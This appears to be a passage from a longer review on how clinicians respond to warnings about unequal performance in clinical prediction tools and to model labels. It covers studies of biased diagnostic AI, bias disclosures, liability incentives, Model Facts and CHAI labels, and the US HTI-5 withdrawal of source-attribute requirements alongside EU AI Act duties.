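A clinician who knows that a ward tool misses more deteriorating patients in one group should be less reassured when it raises no flag for someone in that group. Whether clinicians respond this way is unknown. A limited search found no trial that randomly assigned clinicians to see or not see a warning about unequal performance or subgroup figures beside a prediction.

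All the evidence below is therefore indirect. Some of it comes from clinicians who used biased models without any warning, and some from research without a comparison group in which doctors read a notice about a model's training data. The rest comes from members of the public who made decisions about loans, parole and fictitious patients.

### Biased models with no warning

Jabbour and colleagues' 2023 trial in *JAMA* shows what can happen when nobody warns clinicians that a model is biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read real cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or COPD. Without AI, about 73% of their diagnoses were correct. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised this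 by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when clinicians also saw a heatmap of the areas of the chest X-ray the model had used.

The researchers also built models that were wrong for particular kinds of patient, including one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, to about 62%. Heatmaps did not prevent this drop, even when they highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

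At these rates, a tool that made biased predictions for one patient in five would do about as much harm as good, because gains of 2.9 points for each of four patients total 11.6 points, and the loss for the fifth is 11.3.

To recognize the bias from a heatmap, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is bone, remember that bone density falls with age, and conclude that the model is using age instead of signs of infection. A caveat could state the conclusion directly: "This model overestimates pneumonia in patients aged 80 and over." That might work better than a heatmap, but the trial did not test it, and it would work only for biases that somebody had already discovered.

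A warning about the software may not cover a gap that arises when doctors use it. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review of 18 studies, reports that diagnostic software tends to be more accurate on lighter skin than on darker skin. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) tested a system that they describe as fair. Its suggestions made both dermatologists and primary care physicians more accurate, but widened the primary care physicians' accuracy gap between light and dark skin. A developer who had tested only the software would have seen no reason for a warning, so a hospital has to test doctors and software together to find such a gap.

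### A notice about the training data

The closest evidence on how doctors respond to a warning comes from *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 32 physicians, nearly all still in training, reviewed 12 versions of one case, a 62-year-old man with multiple myeloma (a bone marrow cancer). They chose between two unnamed treatments, "red" and "blue".

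They made the choice three times for each version. They first saw the results of a randomised trial, which always favoured red, and then a model's predictions for this patient. Finally, they read whether the model's training data included patients like him and how well the model had performed in external validation. Hussain and colleagues had simulated both the trial and the model.

In four versions the man had chronic kidney disease, and the physicians read that the training data contained no similar patients. Their confidence in their choice and their rating of the model's reliability fell in all four. In four other versions, he did not meet the trial's entry criteria, but the physicians read that the training data represented him well. Both ratings rose in these versions, so the physicians had evidently understood the information about the training data.

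The physicians' choices were less consistent. In one of the kidney disease versions, the model predicted no survival benefit from red, and 23 of the 32 physicians switched to blue. Only three changed their choice after reading a notice about the training data. In another version, the model also predicted worse side effects with blue, and nine changed their choice after the notice.

Hussain and colleagues see the initial switch towards the model's preferred treatment as a sign of automation bias. It is less clear whether physicians should have abandoned that treatment after the notice. The man was too frail to have entered the trial, so the trial did not cover patients like him either, and a physician who stopped trusting the model had no better evidence to use. The physicians had to choose red or blue and could not order a test or postpone the decision.

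The validation figures may have weakened the notice. In an interview, one physician called the notice "a disclaimer and not a big deal since it had good performance". Another said, "It gives me more confidence because it's being honest about it". Good overall performance is weak evidence that a model will work for a kind of patient absent from its training data. Putting an overall accuracy figure next to an equity caveat may therefore falsely reassure clinicians.

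Six physicians also worked through the kidney disease case in which few had changed their minds, this time with a researcher present. They tended to return to the treatment that the trial supported once they learned about the training data. Hussain and colleagues suspect that being observed affected them. If so, developers who watch clinicians respond to a caveat may overestimate its effect.

Every physician saw the notice, always in the last step and together with the validation figures. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the notice from that of the figures or of thinking about the case a third time. Kidney disease appeared in a third of the cases, so physicians may have learned to expect the notice.

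### Bias disclosures outside medicine

Researchers have tested explicit warnings about bias on members of the public. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 350 online participants used a model's predictions to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers had trained the model to be biased against women. For some participants the model used the applicant's gender, and for others it used the applicant's college, where attendance at a women's college counted against the applicant.

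After judging ten applicants, participants learned that the model had predicted repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. They also learned that, under a common rule for avoiding discrimination, the lower acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the higher one. They then judged ten more applicants. Some participants also saw charts explaining how each fact about the applicant had affected the prediction.

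| | Model used gender | Model used college |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure without explanations | No clear change | More participants recognised the unfairness, but only if they also learned which colleges were mainly for women. Decisions were no fairer. |
| Disclosure with explanations | Participants accepted more women, but the ratio of women to men accepted did not clearly improve. | Participants rated the model as less fair, and their decisions became fairer. |

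Participants needed both to know that the model was biased and to see where the bias entered a particular prediction. But before the disclosure, participants who saw explanations had accepted fewer women than those who did not. Participants who had both explanations and disclosure made decisions no fairer than those who had neither, so the disclosure mainly undid the harm done by the explanations. Some participants simply trusted the model, and one wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

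*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. In the study, 48 people in the US decided whether to grant parole to prisoners, using profiles adapted from court records. They decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was and which ethnic group it disadvantaged. The researchers used random numbers to generate the charts, half of which showed high bias and half low.

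They measured fairness as the difference between a participant's accuracy on Black prisoners and on White prisoners, ignoring its direction. This gap was smallest when participants saw the charts, but that was also the condition in which they made the most decisions:

| | Alone | With AI recommendation | With recommendation and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
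| Reported accuracy gap (percentage points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected by chance (percentage points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |

The last row shows the average gap for people who have no racial bias and are right 60% of the time, roughly the accuracy of these participants. A participant who makes eight decisions judges only four prisoners from each group, so getting three right in one group and two in the other produces a gap of 25 points. The reported gaps are no larger than chance would produce and shrink in the same way, so they are poor evidence that the charts made anyone fairer. Daish and colleagues do report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the different numbers of decisions.

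Other results from the study give little evidence that the charts changed behaviour. Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the charts and 56.6% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Their average usability rating for the software fell from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. When asked about the charts, they identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

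In a third experiment, the researchers did not tell participants that one tool was biased, but participants may have noticed. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide from lists of symptoms whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each participant used two screening tools, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other trained mostly on dengue cases. The second tool therefore diagnosed dengue far too often. The researchers chose the cases shown to participants so that half of each tool's advice was correct.

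| | Balanced tool | Tool trained mostly on dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance (adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer) | 55% | 12% |
| Relative self-reliance (kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice) | 58% | 75% |

With the unbalanced tool, people rejected more of the wrong advice, but they also rejected nearly all of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes. Some of this was sensible, because they had read that dengue was very rare in Europe and the tool kept suggesting it. Yet as the experiment went on, they chose dengue more often before seeing the tool's answer, so they seem to have absorbed its bias even while distrusting it. The bias concerned diseases, not groups of patients, so the experiment shows only how people might react to a tool that is consistently wrong in one direction.

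These results may not apply to clinicians, who have medical knowledge and can examine the patient when they doubt a prediction. Clinicians also have less time, and their errors can harm a patient.

The standard of fairness also differs between lending and hospital care. People in the loan study had the simple target of bringing acceptance rates for women and men closer together. A hospital should not aim to flag equal shares of every group if some groups are sicker than others. A warning that a tool has low sensitivity in a group doesn't give a nurse a comparable target or identify the patients the tool has missed.

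### Four ways to respond

A clinician who reads a warning about unequal performance can ignore it, examine the patient more closely, give the tool less weight for everyone in the affected group, or stop using it for that group. These responses can have very different consequences. In the earlier group of 1,000 patients, where the tool's sensitivity was 64%, it flags 64 of the 100 patients who deteriorate and 135 of the 900 who stay stable.

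| Response to the caveat | Deteriorating patients found | Patients examined |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it and examine every flagged patient | 64 | 199 |
| Examine unflagged patients as well | 82 | 1,000 |
| Discount the tool and examine half of the flagged patients | 32 | about 100 |
| Stop using the tool | 0 | 0 |

The table assumes that examinations reveal every deterioration in flagged patients and half of those in unflagged patients, whose signs may be less obvious. As before, it also assumes that staff notice no deterioration without a prompt.

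In this example, discounting the tool makes the original problem worse, even though it seems cautious. The caveat means the tool finds too few of the patients who deteriorate, and staff who act on fewer flags will find even fewer. Only closer examination helps, but it takes much more work. Staff would examine 801 more patients to find 18 who deteriorate, or about 45 for each one. A ward could reduce this work by re-examining only patients just below the threshold, such as the patient at 16%.

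The right response depends on the model's fault. If a model gives everyone over 80 a high pneumonia score, a high score for a patient in that age group is weak evidence of pneumonia, and a clinician would be right to discount it or ignore it completely.

Before clinicians stop using a tool for a group, they also need to know how accurate they are without it. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* compares the accuracy of AI models with that of human practitioners. In the country or city where developers had built the model, the AI was right 82.9% of the time and the practitioners 77.3%. Elsewhere, the AI was right 74.1% of the time and the practitioners 76.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. A warning that the AI is less accurate elsewhere would be true, but it would not show that practitioners should overrule it there.

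None of the experiments shows which of these responses clinicians would choose. The physicians in Hussain and colleagues' study could not examine the patient, and the people who gave up on the dengue-prone tool were not clinicians. A useful trial would let clinicians request another examination. It should also include patients outside the group named in the warning, because a warning about one group might make clinicians trust the tool less for everyone.

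### When liability discourages use

Doctors may also avoid a tool for legal reasons. *Algorithm Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) studies this with a theoretical economic model. The model is based on a US rule that bars healthcare providers from discriminating through clinical algorithms and requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce disparities. The paper contains no data on how physicians have responded to the rule.

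In the model, a physician chooses between two treatments, one of which is right for the patient. She has an initial opinion and can consult an AI tool, which is less accurate for a disadvantaged group. If she follows a wrong recommendation for a patient in that group, she may incur a liability cost. She faces no such cost for other patients, or for anyone if the tool is equally accurate in both groups.

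An invented example shows when a clinician would consult a prediction tool. Suppose she earns 100 points for choosing the right treatment and none for the wrong one, and loses 5 points for consulting the tool. If the tool is right for 85% of disadvantaged patients, following it earns her an average of 80 points (85 − 5) for those patients. Her own choice earns the same average when she is 80% sure of it, so she consults the tool whenever she is less sure than that.

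Suppose she also loses 100 points in liability for each wrong recommendation she follows in this group. Because 15% of the recommendations are wrong, she loses an average of 15 points each time she follows the tool, which reduces the value of following it to 65 points. She therefore consults it only when she is less than 65% sure of her own choice. The table assumes her certainty is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 100%.

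| | Tool's accuracy | Consults it without liability | Consults it with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 90% | 70% of patients | 70% of patients |
| Disadvantaged group | 85% | 60% of patients | 30% of patients |

The liability was meant to protect disadvantaged patients from a less accurate tool, but in this example it halves their access to a tool that would often have helped them.

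Luan and colleagues find that higher liability can reverse this effect. The company that makes the tool is paid each time a physician uses it, so it loses income when physicians avoid it. As liability rises, the company has more reason to improve accuracy for the disadvantaged group. Beyond a certain level of liability, it switches to a design with equal accuracy, which removes this liability, and physicians start using the tool more again.

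Simply requiring a tool to be equally accurate for two groups can harm both. Improving accuracy for the disadvantaged group costs more, for instance because there are fewer data, so the company that makes the tool may meet the requirement by making it much less accurate for the advantaged group and only slightly more accurate for the other. Physicians who earn a fee for using the tool may also consult it when it does not help the patient.

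In Luan and colleagues' model, the physician knows how accurate the tool is for each group. A real physician might learn this from an equity caveat and then stop consulting the tool for the patients the caveat was meant to protect. The size of this effect is unknown. The model omits malpractice law, and a physician who fears being sued for ignoring good advice might use the tool more. A hospital could check for the effect by comparing how often its staff consult the tool for each group before and after it adds a caveat.

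### Warn, repair or restrict

Instead of warning clinicians about a faulty model, developers can repair it or stop it from making predictions where it is unreliable. Repair is usually better when developers know the error. If a model overestimates the probability of pneumonia in people over 80, its developers can correct the estimates once for every patient and clinician, whereas a warning requires each clinician to remember the error and adjust for it correctly every time. In the study by Hussain and colleagues, physicians often kept their choice even after a warning had lowered their confidence in it.

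Developers cannot always repair a model that performs worse for one group. They may have too few patients from that group to retrain the model, or the data may lack the measurement that would improve it. A hospital that has bought the software may have no access to the model. Goyal and colleagues mention this limited access as a reason to disclose bias. A repair may also take far longer than adding a warning, which a hospital can do within days.

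Some apparent fixes for unequal performance change the clinical trade-off instead of correcting an error. For example, a hospital could lower the decision threshold for a group in which a tool has low sensitivity, so that the tool flags more of the patients who deteriorate. But if the estimates in that group are well calibrated, the hospital would be accepting more false alarms per justified alarm than in other groups. That might be reasonable if staff tend to overlook deterioration in those patients, but the hospital should make the decision openly.

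Restricting the tool for a group makes sense when it performs worse in that group than clinicians do without it. Otherwise, the restriction removes useful support, and the earlier experiment with withheld predictions suggests that clinicians may treat a missing score much like a low one. If nobody has tested the model in a group, its developers could run it in the background and compare its predictions with patients' outcomes before clinicians see the predictions.

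A warning based on a raw comparison between groups can also mislead. Ladhania and colleagues found in a second, independent model that differences in measured performance between Black and White patients again shrank after matching. A warning about the original differences would partly have reflected which patients were in each group, but clinicians might have blamed the model.

Caveats are easiest to justify when they give clinicians something specific to do. A doctor who reads "Less accurate in Black patients" can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low. "Pulse oximeters can overestimate oxygen in Black patients; consider an arterial blood test if the patient looks unwell" identifies the faulty input and a way to check it. Developers can write a warning like that only if they know why the tool fails, but doctors can then order the test until the tool is fixed.

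## Do clinicians use the labels that describe a model, and must they be provided?

A developer who knows that inaccurate pulse oximeter readings can make a ward tool's risk estimates wrong could put a warning beside each estimate. More often, such information goes on a model label, which describes the model as a whole. Since the end of 2024, US rules have required developers of certified health-record software to support a similar label. The government is withdrawing those rules from 28 December 2026, partly because developers report that most clinicians took little notice of the information.

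### What goes on a label

Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) proposed a one-page label called Model Facts in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*. They had been working on a model that predicts death in hospital, meant to help staff start palliative care early and discuss the goals of treatment. At one meeting, someone asked whether the model could also help decide who went to intensive care.

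A team at Microsoft Research described a model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death. Those patients did well because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to choose who could stay at home might have denied them the treatment that kept them alive. A displayed percentage would not alert a doctor to this problem, so the doctor has to know what the developers built the model to do.

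Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, cite a similar misuse. INFLUENCE estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed curative treatment, but it has also been used in choosing a first treatment.

The layout of Model Facts is based on the labels on food, drugs and medical devices. The sample label is for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It includes warnings to clinicians against using the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, in intensive care without further evaluation, or to assign treatment automatically.

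The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group of health systems and technology companies, published a longer form as a draft in November 2024, CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template* (2024). The two designs put the information that concerns clinicians in different places:

| | Model Facts | CHAI draft template |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | "Uses and directions" and "Warnings" | "Cautioned out-of-scope settings and use cases" and "Known risks and limitations" |
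| Performance | "Validation and performance" | "Key Metrics" |
| Fairness | No section of its own | "Known biases or ethical considerations", "Bias mitigation approaches" and a "Fairness and Equity" metric |
| Uncertainty | No section of its own | No field of its own |

CHAI's template has a space for an interpretation next to each result, which is sensible because clinicians can easily misread a subgroup figure shown alone. But the template lets developers choose the measure, so they could report only an AUC for each group in the fairness box. Sendak and colleagues write that for a clinician who receives an alert, AUC "provides no actionable guidance", though their own sample label includes it along with positive predictive value.

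### A page about other patients

A label is the same for every patient, so it cannot show an individual patient's uncertainty interval or that their lactate result is missing. The clinician has to work out how the label applies to each patient.

The label is also usually kept separate from the prediction. Sendak and colleagues left open whether it should be in the health record, a separate application or an online registry. They also asked how a clinician would find it when a prediction arrives as a text message and nothing shows that a model produced it. A link that appears only in the alert window would not help with patients who don't trigger an alert.

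Clinicians do not need to read a model's label before every decision, just as they do not reread a drug's leaflet before every prescription. A doctor could read the label once and remember that the sepsis model is unsuitable for intensive care. But Sendak and colleagues want each hospital's label to report the model's performance in that hospital's patients, and to change as the model changes. A doctor who moves between hospitals, or who read an older version of the label, may remember figures that no longer apply.

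Developers borrowed the facts box from medicines, where randomised trials had tested it. Sendak and colleagues wrote that their label still needed rigorous testing and was not ready for immediate adoption. Six years later, Mingels and colleagues still described the label as not thoroughly tested. They also cited a study by Frey and colleagues in which readers did not understand the label's table of performance and validation results.

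### What clinicians say they need

Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands between August and November 2024. The researchers had filled in three documents for the same model, and asked each person to comment on them in turn. The documents were a Model Card (a Google format for communication among developers), Model Facts, and TRIPOD-AI (a reporting checklist for research papers).

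The clinicians mainly wanted to compare their own patient with the patients in the training data. They asked where the data came from, whom the developers had left out and how many patients there were. One wanted the number of patients to judge how good the model was. Sample size is a weak guide to that, since the estimates in Barreñada and colleagues' study still varied widely with large training samples. Results from patients who were not in the training data would be a better guide.

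They also wanted performance figures closer to their decisions. Several found AUC hard to use and preferred sensitivity and specificity at a relevant threshold, or counts of false positives and false negatives. One said they could work out what such measures meant each time, but not whether a given value was good. The AI experts asked for an uncertainty band, which they thought would help clinicians notice unusual cases.

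The participants liked the first page of Model Facts best and the Model Card least, but they thought Model Facts should also include the size of the training data, the inclusion and exclusion criteria and the balance between types of patient. Adding all this would make the short page more like TRIPOD-AI, which some said was so close to a research paper that they might as well read the paper. Participants also asked for the usual solution, which is to show a summary on the screen with details a click away.

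Layers work only if people open them, and the clinicians doubted that their colleagues would. They said colleagues would lack time ("people don't have endless time", one said), would probably not read disclaimers and might ignore pop-up warnings. The study's recruitment supports the concern about time. The researchers invited 26 clinicians, of whom eight took part and eight declined for lack of time.

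AI experts suggested that the software should block predictions outside its scope. Some clinicians objected that they could judge the scope themselves. One pointed out that some 72-year-olds are in better condition than their age suggests, so a strict age limit would exclude people the model might suit. The objection has some merit for age, but a doctor cannot tell by looking at the patient whether a model still works after a first episode of sepsis.

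The study is clearly limited as evidence about use because nobody made a clinical decision with any of the documents. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks, and all the clinicians worked in specialist centres. Everybody saw the documents in the same order. The researchers also varied the layout, using bullet points in one document, prose in another and a table in a third, so a preference for Model Facts may partly reflect its layout.

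### Five sentences or ten

In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) tested whether more information about a tool changes what physicians think and decide. They surveyed 420 US physicians in family and internal medicine between May 2023 and January 2024. The physicians read about a 33-year-old woman and an invented AI tool called MedAssist. In one version, she had symptoms of depression and the physicians considered whether to prescribe an antidepressant. In the other, she had symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and they considered whether to refer her for assessment.

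The survey revealed the case in stages and randomised each one. After the type of decision came a description of MedAssist, in either five sentences or ten. The short description covered the hospital's use of the tool, how to use it and which patient records it drew on. The long one added where the developers had built and trained it, the data they had used and its AUC. MedAssist then recommended treatment or recommended against it. (The chance of getting each version depended partly on earlier answers, to keep the groups balanced.)

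Physicians rated three statements on a five-point scale:

| Statement | Effect of the longer description | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Confident in the decision | +0.14 | 0.072 |
| MedAssist raised that confidence | −0.02 | 1.000 |
| MedAssist improved the patient's care | +0.04 | 0.513 |

None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for testing three statements. Physicians given the longer description were also no more or less likely to say they would use MedAssist in practice, or to treat or refer the patient.

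This null result is fairly informative. The published p-values imply 95% intervals of about 0 to 0.29 points for confidence in the decision and −0.15 to 0.23 for improved care, so a large effect on either is unlikely. The physicians were also shown the description, so unopened labels cannot explain the result. In a hospital, where reading the label takes an extra step, the average effect would probably be smaller.

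The paper's statistics contain some small errors. A one-sided p-value of 1.000 is implausible for a difference as small as −0.02, and the adjusted p-values in the abstract are twice those in the results table. Neither error changes the conclusion about the longer description.

Kim and colleagues tested only some of what a label can contain, since the topics they list for the additional sentences do not include a warning, a limit or a result for any group of patients. The study also did not define a right decision, so a rise in confidence would not have shown that the information helped. About 46% of the physicians said they were at most a little familiar with AI, and an AUC may have meant little to them. A short, specific warning might well have had more effect than five sentences of background.

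Physicians who had already used AI or knew it well rated MedAssist's contribution higher, by 0.27 points for confidence and 0.35 for care. Kim and colleagues take this as a reason to train physicians in AI. But they did not randomise experience, and the difference may arise because physicians who like such tools seek them out. Higher ratings also do not show that these physicians are better at judging when to follow the tool.

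By contrast, in Hussain and colleagues' cancer study (described in the previous section), a notice that the training data included no similar patients lowered physicians' confidence, although they often kept their choice of treatment.

The difference may lie in what the physicians learned. Kim and colleagues described the tool in general, while the notice in the cancer study compared the training data with the patient, which is the comparison the Dutch clinicians asked for. This is only a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways, but it suggests a practical design. Software that already holds the patient's age and diagnoses could check them against the model's inclusion criteria and show a one-line notice only when the patient falls outside them.

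### How often does anyone open a label?

There appears to be no published count of how often clinicians open labels in health-record software. Record systems can log these clicks, so suppliers probably have the data or could collect them. The best available statement is a second-hand account in The National Law Review, according to which the US agency that oversees certification justified withdrawing its rules by noting that developers had reported little engagement from most clinical users.

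The claim is plausible and fits what the Dutch clinicians predicted. But the developers who reported it also bore the cost of the rules, and their report is hard to assess without numbers.

Even a real count of label openings could mislead. Suppose a hospital has 500 doctors, each of whom reads the label once when a tool arrives, and the tool then displays a million scores in a year. That is one opening for every 2,000 scores, which looks like neglect even though every doctor has read the label. A better measure would be the share of users who had ever opened the current version, together with a short test of whether they remembered its main warning.

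Hospital committees can also use labels. A committee might read one before buying a tool and decide to keep the tool out of intensive care. Patients could then benefit even if no doctor read the label. Sendak and colleagues wanted such committees to approve both the model and its label, much as hospital committees already oversee medicines. Low use at the bedside would therefore be a better argument against relying on clinicians to read labels than against producing labels at all.

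### What US rules required

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the criteria for certifying US health-record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but providers need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system, according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

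ONC's HTI-1 rule of 2024 required support for "source attributes", which are standard facts about a decision tool, by 31 December 2024. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description by "direct display, drill down, or link out". A link to a document outside the record was enough, so developers could comply without displaying anything beside a prediction.

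For predictive tools, the attributes included the intended use, uses to avoid and descriptions of the training and test data. Several concerned validity (whether the predictions are accurate) and fairness. The regulation, which ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) sets out for developers, divided them by where the evidence came from:

| Source of evidence | Validity | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
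| Development | | Steps taken to make outputs fair and reduce bias |
| Test data from the same source as the training data | Measured result | Measured result |
| Data from another source | Measured result | Measured result |
| The hospital's own data | Measured result and plan for monitoring | Measured result and plan for monitoring |

Developers could mark the results from other sources and from local data as unavailable. A tool untested for fairness outside its original data could therefore comply, although readers would see that those results were missing. None of the attributes covered the uncertainty of an individual patient's estimate.

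ONC hoped clinicians would use the information. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), a leaflet issued that December, urged them to tell their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!" The requirement gave clinicians information to ask for, but it is not evidence that they would ask or that the answers would improve a decision.

### Why ONC is withdrawing them

On 29 December 2025, ONC proposed to remove the source-attribute requirements, almost a year after the deadline for meeting them. The final rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026. From 28 December 2026, it removes all of these requirements, along with a requirement that developers manage the risks of predictive tools.

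The general argument for the rule is about cost and innovation. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the final rule, argues that "removing burdensome and unnecessary requirements" will give developers more time for what providers need. The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes ONC, expects the whole rule to save more than $1.5 billion, only part of which relates to the source attributes.

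According to the law firm Reed Smith, the proposal cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility as the specific objection to the attributes, along with the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The objection describes the evidence correctly. No study described here shows that a model label improved clinicians' decisions, and the largest one found no effect from several facts that labels usually contain.

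It is a weaker argument for repeal. A year was too short for anyone to design, run and publish a good trial of the new attributes in hospitals, so the lack of evidence mostly reflects a lack of research. The argument is also based on the attributes' use in clinical care, but some of their value may lie in helping hospitals choose and restrict tools.

TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association supported much of the proposal but asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion in its current form. Other hospital and clinician groups objected that without standard disclosures, the work of vetting AI would shift to providers. A small rural hospital probably lacks the statisticians that a large teaching hospital may have to test a model on local patients, so it would depend more on what the developer tells it.

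ONC notes that developers may keep a function after certification no longer requires it. For several other criteria, it reasons that the market will preserve the function because it is already so widespread. That reasoning is hard to apply to source attributes. If most users did ignore them, few customers will insist on keeping them, and the hospital committees that want them will have to negotiate. The Legal 500 advises providers to review their software contracts for this reason. Commenters on the proposal also feared that developers would bring back removed functions as paid extras.

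ONC has indicated that it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, HTI-6. In the meantime, some developers will presumably keep their labels and others will drop them, so a hospital could record whether its committee decides differently about tools with and without labels. The comparison would be rough, because developers who keep labels may also build better tools.

### Duties that remain in the United States

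HTI-5 leaves some duties to inform users in place. The National Law Review advises developers of predictive tools to check their customer contracts, nondiscrimination law, and any Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements that apply.

The FDA regulates some clinical prediction tools as medical devices. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a clinician's decision can be excluded from that category if it meets several conditions. One is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so does not have to rely mainly on the software. This condition encourages developers to explain their outputs, but it does not require them to report results by ethnic group or an interval around an estimate.

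Tools that count as medical devices must have labelling with directions for use. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also includes an example of a model card. FDA guidance does not bind developers, who may meet the underlying requirements in another way.

Nondiscrimination law instead requires healthcare providers to look for unfair performance, under the rule on which Luan and colleagues based their economic model. HTI-5 amends the regulations on software certification and on a national network for exchanging records, so it does not change that rule. In a 2024 leaflet, ONC had presented the source attributes as information that would help clinicians comply with the rule. Hospitals therefore keep their duty but lose a standard source of the figures they need. They can still ask for the figures in a contract or test the tool themselves.

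### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act demands more of high-risk systems, which include much medical AI. Article 13 requires the company that provides a system to give instructions to the organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer. These must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups of people. The company must also design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately.

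Article 13 would give European hospitals much of the information that American hospitals are about to lose, but it would not by itself get that information to clinicians at the bedside. The hospital is usually the deployer, so a supplier could send complete instructions to its IT department without any ward nurse seeing them.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design and supply a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and overrule it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

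These duties were due to apply in 2026 and 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The later date generally applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

It is easier to require clinicians to be aware of automation bias than to require them to resist it. A supplier could add a paragraph about it to the manual, and a hospital could ask staff to confirm that they had read it. The respiratory failure experiment suggests this might achieve little, because clinicians missed more treatments after a deferral even though they had confirmed that they understood what a deferral meant.
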